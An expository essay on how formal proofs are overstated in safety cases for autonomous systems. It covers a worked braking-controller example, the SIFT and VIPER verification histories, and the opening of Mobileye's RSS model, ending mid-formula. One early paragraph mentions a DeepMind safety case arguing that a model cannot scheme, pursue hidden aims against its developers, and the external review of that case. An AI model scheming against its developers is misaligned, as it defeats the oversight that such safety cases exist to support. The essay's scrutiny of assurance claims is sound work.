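# Overstated formal proof in safety arguments for autonomous systems

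## What a safety case claims and what a proof can show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice took formal shape in the United Kingdom, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars with machine-learned parts, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems among the fields that have since adopted it. Some safety cases cite mathematics as a reason to trust the system, such as a body of theory like automata theory, a proof about a design, or a "formally verified" component. Even a correct proof can justify much less than the safety case uses it for, because it is about mathematical objects, not the actual machine on a road or in the air.

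### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers around one campus, in daylight, below 30 km/h. Its writers split this claim into smaller ones about the brakes, the sensors and the staff, and keep splitting until each small claim rests on evidence such as test results, service records, analyses or proofs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Writers often draw the whole case as a tree of boxes in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation.

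The words "around one campus, in daylight, below 30 km/h" give the shuttle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for more detail in the top claim, including the exact versions of the system and its AI model, the tasks, and the criteria for acceptable risk. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) adds that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must also address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its surroundings change, attackers adapt and parts fail. The owners of a safety case therefore maintain it until they scrap the system.

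The people who build a system normally write its safety case, and someone with the power to reject the system reads it. Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* reports that the British Ministry of Defence has asked software contractors for a safety case as early as the bid. Car makers now face a similar demand under the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built on a structured safety case. A manufacturer must demonstrate that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, and must keep monitoring the vehicles in service. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety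 case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The rules therefore depend a good deal on the reader's ability to recognize when an impressive argument is unsound.

AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports substantive new concerns about the safety case's scope and its use in decisions. The outside reviewers could find these only because the document was public.

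Daniel Jackson sets a useful standard for safety cases. An independent certifier should be able to check a safety case with far less effort than it took to write. The case should have no gaps that the certifier must fill by intuition, so it must state every unproved assumption explicitly, and someone must be responsible for each one. It should also not claim more than the evidence supports, for example by inferring full correctness from partial testing.

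### What formal verification is

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a model or program has a precisely stated property. A model is a mathematical description of a system or its surroundings, and an assumption is a statement that the proof takes as given. Formal verification addresses only the first of two questions distinguished by the software engineer Barry Boehm and repeated by Luckcuck (2020) in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*: whether one is building the product right (verification) and whether one is building the right product (validation).

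Formal proof appeals to builders of critical systems because it covers every input at once, whereas testing covers only some. For the worst failures of an airliner's systems, engineers aim for a rate of around one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and no test programme can run that long. It is also harder to generalise from tests of software than from tests of a bridge. An engineer can test a bridge under one load and infer how it will behave under a slightly smaller one, but a program may handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one.

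Many formal methods start from an automaton, a mathematical machine with states and rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a visitor passing through locks it again. Model checking is a computer search through all behaviours of such a model for one that breaks a given property. Any such behaviour is a counterexample, a specific run that the engineer can replay and study. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model. Large models are hard to check because each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, and thirty such variables allow more than a billion.

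Theorem proving uses deduction instead of search. A person writes a proof in a formal language, often with software filling in the routine parts, and a small program called a kernel checks every inference. Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states, though it usually takes more labour than search.

Neural network verification applies similar ideas to trained networks, which consist of millions of learned numbers and contain few rules that anyone can read. A typical property is pointwise robustness. For one given image *x* and a small distance *ε*, the proof shows that the network *f* gives every image within that distance the same label:

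for all *x′*, if ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*, then *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

Notice that nothing in the formula requires the label to be right.

All these methods need to be sound, which means they never classify a false property as true. Even with a sound method, many systems are too complex to prove directly, so engineers test them or formally verify a model of the system instead (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*).

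### Facts about the world and the behaviour of a machine

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, explains the gap between a property and safety. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this gap with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile receives one signal when somebody inserts a coin and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. It cannot make anybody pay. It also cannot detect when a visitor enters, even though the zoo's requirement refers to entries.

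Facts about the turnstile close the distance. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone in. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Suppose the program then keeps the barrier locked whenever the count of pushes has caught up with the count of coins, and suppose the lock always closes before the next visitor pushes. The result is a chain of two inequalities:

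entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The mechanism guarantees the left-hand inequality whatever the computer does. The program has to secure the right-hand one.

The general scheme has three letters. *R* is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. *W* stands for the facts about the world that hold with or without the machine. *S* is the specification, a description of what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. Jackson and Zave restrict *S* severely. It may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may refer only to the past. A developer has succeeded when

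*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

where the sign ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the statement on its right. A separate obligation falls on the implementation: the program, running on its machine, must satisfy *S*.

Formal verification of a controller usually yields a result about the specification *S*, or part of it. Showing that the system meets its requirements *R* also takes *W*, the assumptions about the environment, and whether those are true depends on the environment, regardless of what has been proved. Zave's summary of the later work with Michael Jackson says that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

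An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows how *S* can hold while *R* fails. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so the software disabled it unless signals showed that the wheels were turning. *W* included the hidden assumption that an aircraft on the ground has turning wheels. One A320 landed on a wet runway, its tyres slid on the water without turning, the software disabled reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end. In this account, which Daniel Jackson admits to simplifying, the software met its specification, so a correct proof that it did would not have prevented the accident.

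### A braking controller with three states

A small invented example lets the reader follow a whole proof. An automatic braking controller receives two inputs. One is on when the camera software reports an obstacle, and the other is on when the car is stationary. The controller reads both inputs every 0.05 seconds, at a "tick", and has three states.

| State | At the next tick the controller |
|---|---|
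| Cruise | moves to Prepare if there is a report, otherwise stays |
| Prepare (raises brake pressure) | moves to Brake, whatever the inputs |
| Brake (commands full braking) | returns to Cruise if the car is stationary and there is no report, otherwise stays |

The property is "if an obstacle is reported, braking starts within 0.2 seconds". In symbols, for every time *t*,

reported(*t*) ⇒ there is a time *t′* with *t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + 0.2 and braking(*t′*).

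Suppose that an earlier draft of the design had sent the controller from Prepare back to Cruise whenever the report vanished, so that the car would not brake for a flicker in the image. A model checker would have found a counterexample almost immediately, in which the report appears and disappears on alternate ticks and the controller switches between Cruise and Prepare forever without braking. A long series of road tests could miss that pattern, and finding such patterns is what formal verification does best.

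The corrected design in the table satisfies the property. The proof assumes that ticks come on time and that a report stays on until a tick has read it. If the report arrives in Cruise, the controller waits at most 0.05 seconds for the tick that takes it to Prepare and another 0.05 for the tick that takes it to Brake. From Prepare, it needs at most one tick. In Brake, the car is already braking, and the report keeps the controller in that state. Braking therefore starts within 0.1 seconds in every case, which is less than the property allows.

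If the camera software fails to detect a pedestrian in the lane, the input "reported" stays off. In logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the property holds at every instant, even while the controller stays in Cruise and the car drives into the pedestrian. The controller would also satisfy the property with the camera unplugged, because no report would ever arrive.

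To reach the requirement that the car does not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane, *W* has to supply the rest. It must include a distance at which the sensors report every such obstacle, a top speed *v*, and a deceleration *a* that the brakes achieve on the road surface. If the brakes bite as soon as the controller commands them, the car stops within

0.2*v* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, the car travels 4 metres before braking begins and 25 metres while braking, so it stops in 29 metres. Sensors that report every obstacle at 30 metres are just good enough, and the requirement follows. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the stopping distance is 4 + 50 = 54 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h with the same controller and the same valid proof. The proof covers only the 4 metres before braking, while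 the braking distance depends on the tyres and how wet the road is, and the detection distance depends on the sensors.

### Five steps from a theorem to a vehicle

Five steps separate the braking theorem from the claim that a particular car is safe, and the claim can fail at any of them: from requirement to property, from world to model, from component to whole system, from model to running code, and from the proved version to the delivered version.

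*Requirement to property.* The property that engineers prove may not be the one that people want. A controller that brakes all the time satisfies the 0.2-second property but could cause a rear-end collision. Some requirements are impractical to check directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming that rate through real driving would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time, so engineers derive from it separate reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system. Somebody then has to show that meeting the derived targets is enough to meet the original one.

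Luckcuck calls the difference between the design-time model of the surroundings and the real world the "reality gap". In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) simulated more than 1,000 variants of a scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a self-driving car and hesitates, and found several dozen safety violations. They then staged some of the scenes on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy, and got several unsafe runs and one collision. The simulation had identified real dangers, but the real car's paths differed significantly from the simulated ones. Even crude models can be good at finding faults. Luckcuck cites a study of a field robot in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs. But proving that there are no faults requires a more complete model than finding some of them, because a single behaviour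 missing from the model can be fatal.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates three questions: whether a program meets its formal requirement under a model, whether that requirement matches what people intend, and whether the model matches the world. A sound proof settles the first question, given a correct proof checker, and verification projects have achieved this for real systems. The paper argues that nobody can generally certify the other two as settled, although better evidence can reduce the uncertainty about them.

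*Component to whole system.* The braking theorem covers one component in a chain that runs from the camera to the tyres. The rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", another example from Leahy and colleagues, involves perceiving the pedestrian in sensor signals, deciding to stop, and carrying out the stop. Engineers may be able to verify each stage separately, but the results are hard to combine because the first concerns pixels, the second logical states, and the third forces. A stronger analysis covers the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system as they affect each other over time. In the braking example, the theorem would then include the car's speed and the road. Proofs about a network in isolation give little support to claims about the whole system. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness fails to provide evidence for the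 robustness of an autonomous system.

*Model to running code.* The three-state table is a design, but the car runs a program written from it. A programmer might type 0.5 where the design has 0.05. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, might contain an error, or another task might occupy the processor and delay a tick. A proof's trusted base is the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. In Daniel Jackson's view, a safety case may assume that the compiler is correct as long as it lists the assumption, so that the certifier can see who is responsible for it.

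*Proved version to delivered version.* Suppose a later update lengthens the tick from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds to save computing power. The worst case becomes two ticks, or 0.3 seconds, and the property is now false. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to a version of the controller that customers no longer have. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the term "evolution-time assurance" for preserving or restoring a safety argument after such changes. These changes are also a good practical reason to write version numbers into the top claim.

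### Three kinds of theorem and the idea of a formal pedigree

"Mathematically proven" can refer to very different results. A safety case may cite a theorem of a general theory, such as the result that a computer can always determine which states of a finite automaton are reachable. That theorem holds equally for the braking controller and for a controller that never brakes, so it gives no reason to trust either. It does support the engineers' method, because it guarantees that an exhaustive search of their model will end with an answer, given enough time and memory.

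A theorem about a model of this system provides information about the design. For example, the proof that the three-state controller brakes within 0.1 seconds would have failed for the faulty draft. A theorem about the system's code also rules out the programmer's decimal-point error. It still depends on the trusted base, and it does not by itself improve the car's ability to detect the pedestrian.

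A formal pedigree is the mathematical theory, proof or verified part that a safety argument cites as a reason for trust. Citing one is legitimate, and Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, show how to do so honestly for a model-checking result. They split the claim that a model has some property into three smaller claims, each with its own evidence: that the formal specification correctly expresses the property, that the model checker found no violation, and that a successful run justifies concluding that no violation exists. The tool's output supports only the second claim. The top claim in their diagram is about a model, so a separate argument is needed to show that the model resembles the real system.

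Other groups are building tools that keep these links visible. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) places each result under a claim that names the verification method, and places that claim under the software requirement it supports. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for software that monitors other systems as they run. Users can display every goal the verifier proved and arrange the goals in a diagram with the verifier's own assumptions. The same report observes that there are few examples of formal methods being deployed successfully in safety-critical practice, so writers of safety cases have little precedent to follow.

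A safety case can legitimately cite formal verification when it gives the exact property and the kind of theorem, lists the assumptions, and offers separate evidence for each of the five steps that its conclusion depends on. For the braking controller, a fair version would read: "Model checking shows that controller design 2.1 commands braking within 0.2 seconds of any report from the camera software; track trials measure how often that software misses an obstacle; and code review and timing tests link the design to release 2.1.4." The unqualified claim that "the car's braking system is formally verified" deserves distrust.

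## Two proofs reported as more than they were: the SIFT flight computer and the VIPER chip

In the 1980s, two groups tried to prove mathematically that a safety-critical computer worked. One group worked on SIFT, an American flight computer, and the other on VIPER, a British microprocessor. Both groups did serious mathematics, but both projects led to published claims that went well beyond what had been proved. Outside experts later compared the claims with the proofs, and their comparisons show fairly exactly where the results were overstated.

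### SIFT and a failure rate too low to test

NASA expected future airliners to have so little natural stability that a pilot could not take over from a failed computer. It therefore wanted a flight control system with a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or an average of at most one failure in ten billion hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, as NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) points out, so the agency looked to mathematical proof for part of the evidence.

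NASA sponsored SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a research computer, to find out whether the target could be met. SIFT had between five and eight identical processors, each with its own clock and memory. At least three processors ran each task, and the software took a majority vote on their results so that one faulty processor could not corrupt the answer. The software also looked for permanently failed processors and made the others ignore them, a step called reconfiguration. NASA hired SRI International, a research institute in California, to develop tools for proving such computers correct and to try them on SIFT.

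SRI's researchers described SIFT at four levels of detail. The top level, the "I/O" specification, treated the computer almost as a single machine: if a task is switched on and enough of its processors are working, its result is the correct one. The Replication level added the copies of each task and the voting. The Activity level added the timetable that each processor follows by its own clock. At the bottom, the PrePost level listed what must be true before and after each piece of the program runs, and below that came the program itself, in the language Pascal. The aim was to prove each level from the one beneath it:

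PrePost ⇒ Activity ⇒ Replication ⇒ I/O.

If the program satisfies the PrePost conditions, the chain guarantees the behaviour described in the short top-level specification. A flight engineer could then judge the design by reading only that specification.

In 1981 two SRI researchers published a paper on the method used "to demonstrate rigorously that the SIFT computer meets its reliability requirements". In 1982 they wrote that the formal proof was "completed all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". In July 1983 NASA brought about twenty researchers, including known advocates and known sceptics of formal verification, to Atlanta for two days to examine the work.

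### What the panel found

SRI had a machine-checked but still incomplete proof that a SIFT computer in a safe state runs its scheduled tasks on correct inputs and masks processor faults in the results. According to NASA, a full validation had to show that the computer calculates the right functions, does so in time, and fails rarely enough. SRI's proof concerned only the first of these. The researchers had hoped to put a model of failure rates at the top of the hierarchy, but they gave this up when they realised that they could not prove anything about such rates.

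The 1982 paper did admit that the proof of reconfiguration was still to come, though readers may not have seen how much depended on it. Suppose that each processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight and that a task runs on three of them. Without reconfiguration, the vote can go wrong once two of the three have failed, which has a probability of about

3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

That is thirty times NASA's limit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a proof of correct voting can be valid even when the computer falls far short of its reliability target.

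SRI also assumed that the compiler and the processor hardware were correct, and it made little progress on verifying the assembly code. One attempt to verify the routine that starts each task failed partly because the formal description of the processor filled the theorem prover's entire memory. The Pascal that SRI verified was a cleaned-up version. In the running program, an ordinary assignment statement could also broadcast data to every processor, and SRI had no formal account of that second meaning. Programmers had written the delivered code before the PrePost specification existed. One panel member concluded that it was impossible to speak of "SIFT as a verified system" until somebody connected the code to the specification.

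The panel also found faults in the mathematics. SRI had written its own axioms for some ordinary notions, such as the equality of two sequences, and three of these axioms were either inconsistent or did not mean what SRI intended. Any statement can be derived from an inconsistent axiom, and a proof checker will accept the derivation. One reviewer thought that the three errors would be disturbing in a production tool but had no direct bearing on work at the research stage. That is a reasonable judgement of the research, but it does not support a claim that the proof was complete.

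The top-level specification was harder to understand than SRI had expected. A room of experts needed a day and a half to understand it, which undermines the idea that a flight engineer could read it and see that it was right. After the meeting, SRI researcher José Meseguer worked out the mathematical basis of the method, and SRI realised that the top level placed no limit on which tasks could be switched on together. In effect, the specification stated that SIFT could execute all its tasks simultaneously. The lower levels contained the scheduling limits, but nobody had carried them up to the top level. SRI described the missing steps as relatively simple and stood by the proofs it had finished.

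The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading". It added that in many cases the problem was omissions from the publications rather than false statements in them. Several members said the literature had led them to believe that work had been done when it had not. One worried that verification could create undue confidence, and compared this to putting too few lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship.

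### SRI's side

SRI replied that the project was research, meant to advance verification with SIFT as the trial case, just as SIFT itself was meant to advance fault-tolerant design and not to equip an aircraft. That excuses leaving the proof unfinished, but not describing it as finished. SRI was careful in its statements to the panel, writing that the design verification, even if complete, could not "prove" SIFT "reliable", because the theorems concerned mathematical objects and somebody still had to show that these matched the physical machine. If the papers of 1981 and 1982 had included this caveat, the panel would have had much less to complain about.

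The work also had a practical result that did not depend on finishing the proof. During the manual and mechanical verification, SRI found four faults in the design, all weaknesses in fault tolerance under special circumstances, and SIFT's designers changed the implementation to remove them. Even knowing the faults, SRI's researchers could not think of a test sequence likely to have exposed them. This was their opinion, and nobody ran a test campaign to check it. It is plausible because a test has to create the right combination of failures at the right moment, whereas a proof attempt gets stuck wherever the design does not support the next step. The project also produced lasting work on how computers can agree when some of them are faulty.

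### VIPER: a microprocessor for lives at risk

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, developed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability). Kershaw (1987) explained in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that the laboratory wanted its own chip because commercial microprocessors were too complex to verify and their makers had not specified them fully. Most also carried on after an arithmetic overflow, when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. VIPER stops and signals an error, so that a second computer or a simpler backup can take over. It also stops if the memory fails to reply within 63 clock cycles. To keep the design simple enough to analyse, the engineers left out interrupts, and the first version could not multiply.

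Kershaw, who led the project, wrote that a proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification when it runs on hardware that meets its own, and that either specification may be wrong.

The advertising claimed more. RSRE had contracted Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to carry out the machine-checked proofs. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes a sentence, printed both in a brochure from Charter Technologies, the company licensed to exploit the chip, and on a registration form for an RSRE symposium, that called VIPER the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". A second piece of promotional material stated that the "gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification". Gates are the elementary circuits that make up a chip, so this meant that the whole design had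 been proved from top to bottom.

NASA, which collaborated with British aerospace researchers, commissioned a Texas company, Computational Logic, to check the VIPER proof. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that the chip was described at four levels. The top level states how one instruction changes the memory and the registers, the small stores inside the processor. The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and performing the arithmetic. The block level describes units such as the instruction decoder and how they work together. The lowest level describes the gates.

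| Link between levels | Work on the link | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | An RSRE scientist's proof by hand, then Cohn's machine-checked proof | Errors in the specification invalidated the first; Cohn completed the second after correcting them |
| Major state and block | None; Cohn went directly from top to block instead | No proof |
| Top and block | Cohn's machine-checked analysis | Unfinished |
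| Block and gates | RSRE's simulation of selected inputs | No proof that the inputs covered every case |

Cohn's completed proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences, but it covered very little of what a processor does. Both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to evaluate it. The theorem would still have held if that expression had described a unit that added incorrectly. No proof led from the major-state level down to the blocks, so the one finished proof was not part of a chain from the specification to the gates.

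Cohn derived what the block-level design does with every type of instruction and proved that no type was missing. The results still had to be shown to match the top level, which was difficult even for addition. The top-level description cuts a 34-bit sum down to 32 bits, while the block-level description cuts down a 33-bit sum. An engineer can see that these are equivalent, but proving it with a theorem prover required basic lemmas about strings of bits that nobody had developed. In other cases the match was far less obvious. With resources limited, Cohn gave the results to the designers, who looked through them and saw no definite errors.

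Between the blocks and the gates, RSRE used a method it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is always 0, so a single simulation with the other input marked "unknown" covers both of that input's possible values. With enough such shortcuts, an engineer can simulate every case, which is as good as a proof. RSRE ran more than 6,000 patterns and found errors that it thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but it never proved that the patterns covered every case. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was too large for the method, so RSRE simulated eight 4-bit slices and relied on conventional engineering arguments for how they fitted together. RSRE later replaced the method. In August 1989, well over a year after the advertisements appeared, it used the new one to check VIPER's successor, the VIPER 1A, except for its error-detecting comparators.

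Brock and Hunt concluded that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded". A reader might suspect Hunt of partiality, because he had designed and verified his own processor and the report repeatedly measures VIPER against a related design, the FM8502. But Cohn, whose work RSRE funded, had reached much the same view earlier. *Computer Weekly* reported that John Cullyer, formerly RSRE's chief scientist on VIPER, had also indicated that he agreed with a draft of the American report.

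### Safety features outside the specification

Even if RSRE and Cambridge had completed every link in the proof, it would not have covered several of the features that made VIPER attractive for safety-critical work. The top-level specification assumes that every memory access succeeds, and it cannot describe an external reset or error signal. A complete proof against it therefore could not have shown that VIPER stops after 63 cycles without a reply from memory. Brock and Hunt report that RSRE knew about these omissions. To repair them, the scientists would have had to add some notion of time to the specification, and they did not feel confident about doing that when they began.

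The formal specification of VIPER's arithmetic had a related problem. According to the informal description, the chip stops on overflow in signed addition, meaning addition of numbers that may be negative. The formal specification does not cover signed numbers. It describes operations on rows of bits without relating them to the integers they represent. Even with a complete proof of the chip, a programmer could not have used the specification to prove that a VIPER program adds two integers correctly.

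### The dispute over the word "proof"

Charter Technologies obtained its licence around the start of 1988. That April, a defence minister told Parliament he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official parliamentary record. Cohn delivered the critical report on the block level to RSRE a month later, but Charter maintained it did not see the findings until mid-1989.

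The first trouble came from a customer, Teknis, an Australian company that was building a railway signalling system around the chip. According to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) circulated in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, Teknis had been working with VIPER for eighteen months when it learned of the critical reports, and it threatened legal action for misrepresentation. The Ministry of Defence replied that the dispute was about how to interpret the words used to describe VIPER's dependability. Marconi, which made the chip's circuits, said it had seen neither Cohn's report nor the American one.

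In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that the company had wasted money and staff time as a result. RISKS Digest (1991), an online forum about computer hazards, reprinted a newspaper account of how the case ended. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to post £75,000 as security for its legal costs. Charter ceased trading on 2 May 1991 and planned to enter voluntary liquidation on 4 June. Its managing director blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew other, unrelated contracts. Charter dropped the action, so no court ruled on whether the claim of proof was true.

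Charter is hard to treat simply as a victim, because its own brochure had included the claim. The case shows how a statement about mathematics can pass from a laboratory to a licensee and then to a railway contractor without anyone checking it against the proofs.

The ministry gave its fullest defence in May 1991, when a minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER was proved (Hansard, 1991). He argued that this should not detract from the achievement. He said that VIPER was the first microchip designed to a formal mathematical specification, that its developers had verified it by the best methods available, and that nobody had found an error in the design. He added that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system. All this may have been true, but none of it proves that the gates conform to the specification, and the advertising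 had promised such a proof.

Cohn reports that VIPER's designers at RSRE understood verification to mean a complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. By that standard, the advertised proof did not exist. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, interprets the affair as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". This is partly right, since engineers, mathematicians and lawyers do expect different things from the word. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie recalls predicting in 1987, with two colleagues, that the demand for proofs about computers would one day force a court to rule on the nature of mathematical proof, and Charter's lawsuit nearly led to such a ruling.

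### Fetzer's objection and the reply to it

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical criticism, arguing in *Communications of the ACM* that nobody can prove anything about a physical device. A proof shows that one statement follows from others, but a chip overheats and wears out, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. On this view, it would be a mistake to say that the chip had been proved correct even if every proof in the table above were complete. Kershaw conceded the point in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, writing that a truly formal proof of hardware is impossible because "ultimately physics makes its own rules". For that reason, he added, his team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

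The strongest reply is that proof can be useful even if all this is true. SRI had already made this argument to the panel in Atlanta, five years before Fetzer's article, in statements that NASA published. A proof lets engineers start from facts that are simple and easy to measure, and deduce others that are complicated or impossible to measure. For SIFT, a laboratory can measure how often one processor fails and how fast its clock drifts, but it can't observe a failure rate of one in a billion flights for the whole system. A mathematical argument from those measurements to the system's failure rate is worth having, even though its starting points are only well-supported observations.

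Testing also assumes, without proof, that the system will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. SRI considered this less likely to hold than the assumptions behind a formal proof, but it valued having two methods that rest on different assumptions. Engineers can use tests to check whether the model matches the machine, and use the model to cover cases that no test will reach.

Fetzer is right that the word "proof" does not strictly apply to a chip, and a safety case should respect that. But his argument does not show that a proof about a good model adds nothing, or explain what went wrong with VIPER. The missing links in the table were between mathematical descriptions, where proof was possible but nobody had finished it. The minister's phrase about theoreticians fits Fetzer's question fairly well, but whether the proofs had been finished was a matter of fact.

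### Four ways to inflate a result

The most direct way to overstate a proof is to report unfinished work as finished. The 1982 SIFT paper did this when it described a proof that extended to the Pascal program. VIPER's promoters went further. According to Cohn, the chips had been manufactured and were being advertised before the attempt to verify the block level began. The five steps from a theorem to a vehicle do not catch this kind of overstatement because they start from a theorem that exists, so a reviewer has to establish first that it does.

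A report can also present a part as the whole. SRI verified selected sections of a program, and Cohn's completed proof covered the order of events inside a processor but not its arithmetic. The verified part is rarely a fair sample, because researchers naturally begin with whatever their tools can handle. The proofs omitted SIFT's interrupts and VIPER's memory time-outs because they were difficult to model, and one would expect more design errors in difficult features. Cohn makes a similar point about electrical effects and timing, which lay below the block level and seemed especially likely to hide mistakes. Cohn therefore wants anyone who calls a design "verified" always to state the level at which the proof stops.

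Sometimes the proof is complete for what it covers, and the inflation comes from the word that replaces the property. A theorem about SIFT's voting became evidence that the computer met its "reliability requirements", although it contained no probabilities. In VIPER's case the lost detail was a set of conditions. Cohn's analysis of the block level assumed that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction, that the memory time-out never occurs and that no error signal is present at the start. In a formal statement these appear as the first half of an if–then sentence:

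normal conditions ⇒ the instruction has the specified effect.

Advertising a chip as "proven correct" leaves out the assumptions the proof depends on. That might be harmless for most products, but customers wanted VIPER largely for how it would behave in abnormal conditions, when those assumptions may not hold.

Finally, a report can credit one version of a system with a proof about another. SRI's cleaned-up Pascal is the clearest example, and the panel noted that the delivered program was still changing. VIPER had a less visible form of the same problem. Cohn found errors in RSRE's formal models, and Brock and Hunt describe one in which the model tested the previous instruction for legality instead of the one just fetched. Cohn also made a mistake of this kind, swapping the names of two lines when turning RSRE's block diagram into logic. The swapped version produced plausible results for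 some time before Cohn noticed the mistake, more or less by chance. None of RSRE's errors appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This weakens the case for the proofs, because there is little reason to think that a theorem about the model applies to chips that were not built from it.

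## The proved property and the safety people want: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in self-driving cars

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought that year, published a mathematical model of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). VIPER's reviewers had to establish whether a proof existed at all, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the RSS proof for anyone to check in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The remaining question is how far the property they proved is from what a passenger would mean by a safe car.

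The three researchers wanted a way to show that a car is safe without relying on test mileage. By their figures, a human driver in the United States has a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and they expected society to demand that machines do a thousand times better. That target, 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, matches the rate engineers aim for in airliners and is just as impractical to confirm by testing. A road test would take about thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The researchers therefore set out to prove that the car's decisions are safe, assuming that its hardware and software work without error.

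*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper that introduced RSS, acknowledges that no driving rule can guarantee that a car will never crash. On a three-lane motorway, a car in the middle lane with traffic all around it cannot stop a neighbouring car from steering into it. It could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The paper therefore adopts a more realistic standard based on the duty of care in tort law, the law of harms that people do to one another. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care, and RSS tries to define "reasonable" mathematically.

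### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS has five rules, which amount to the following:

1. Do not run into anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule has the simplest mathematics. Imagine one car following another in a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too. The gap is safe if the rear car stops before reaching the front one. The smallest safe gap is

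*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car.

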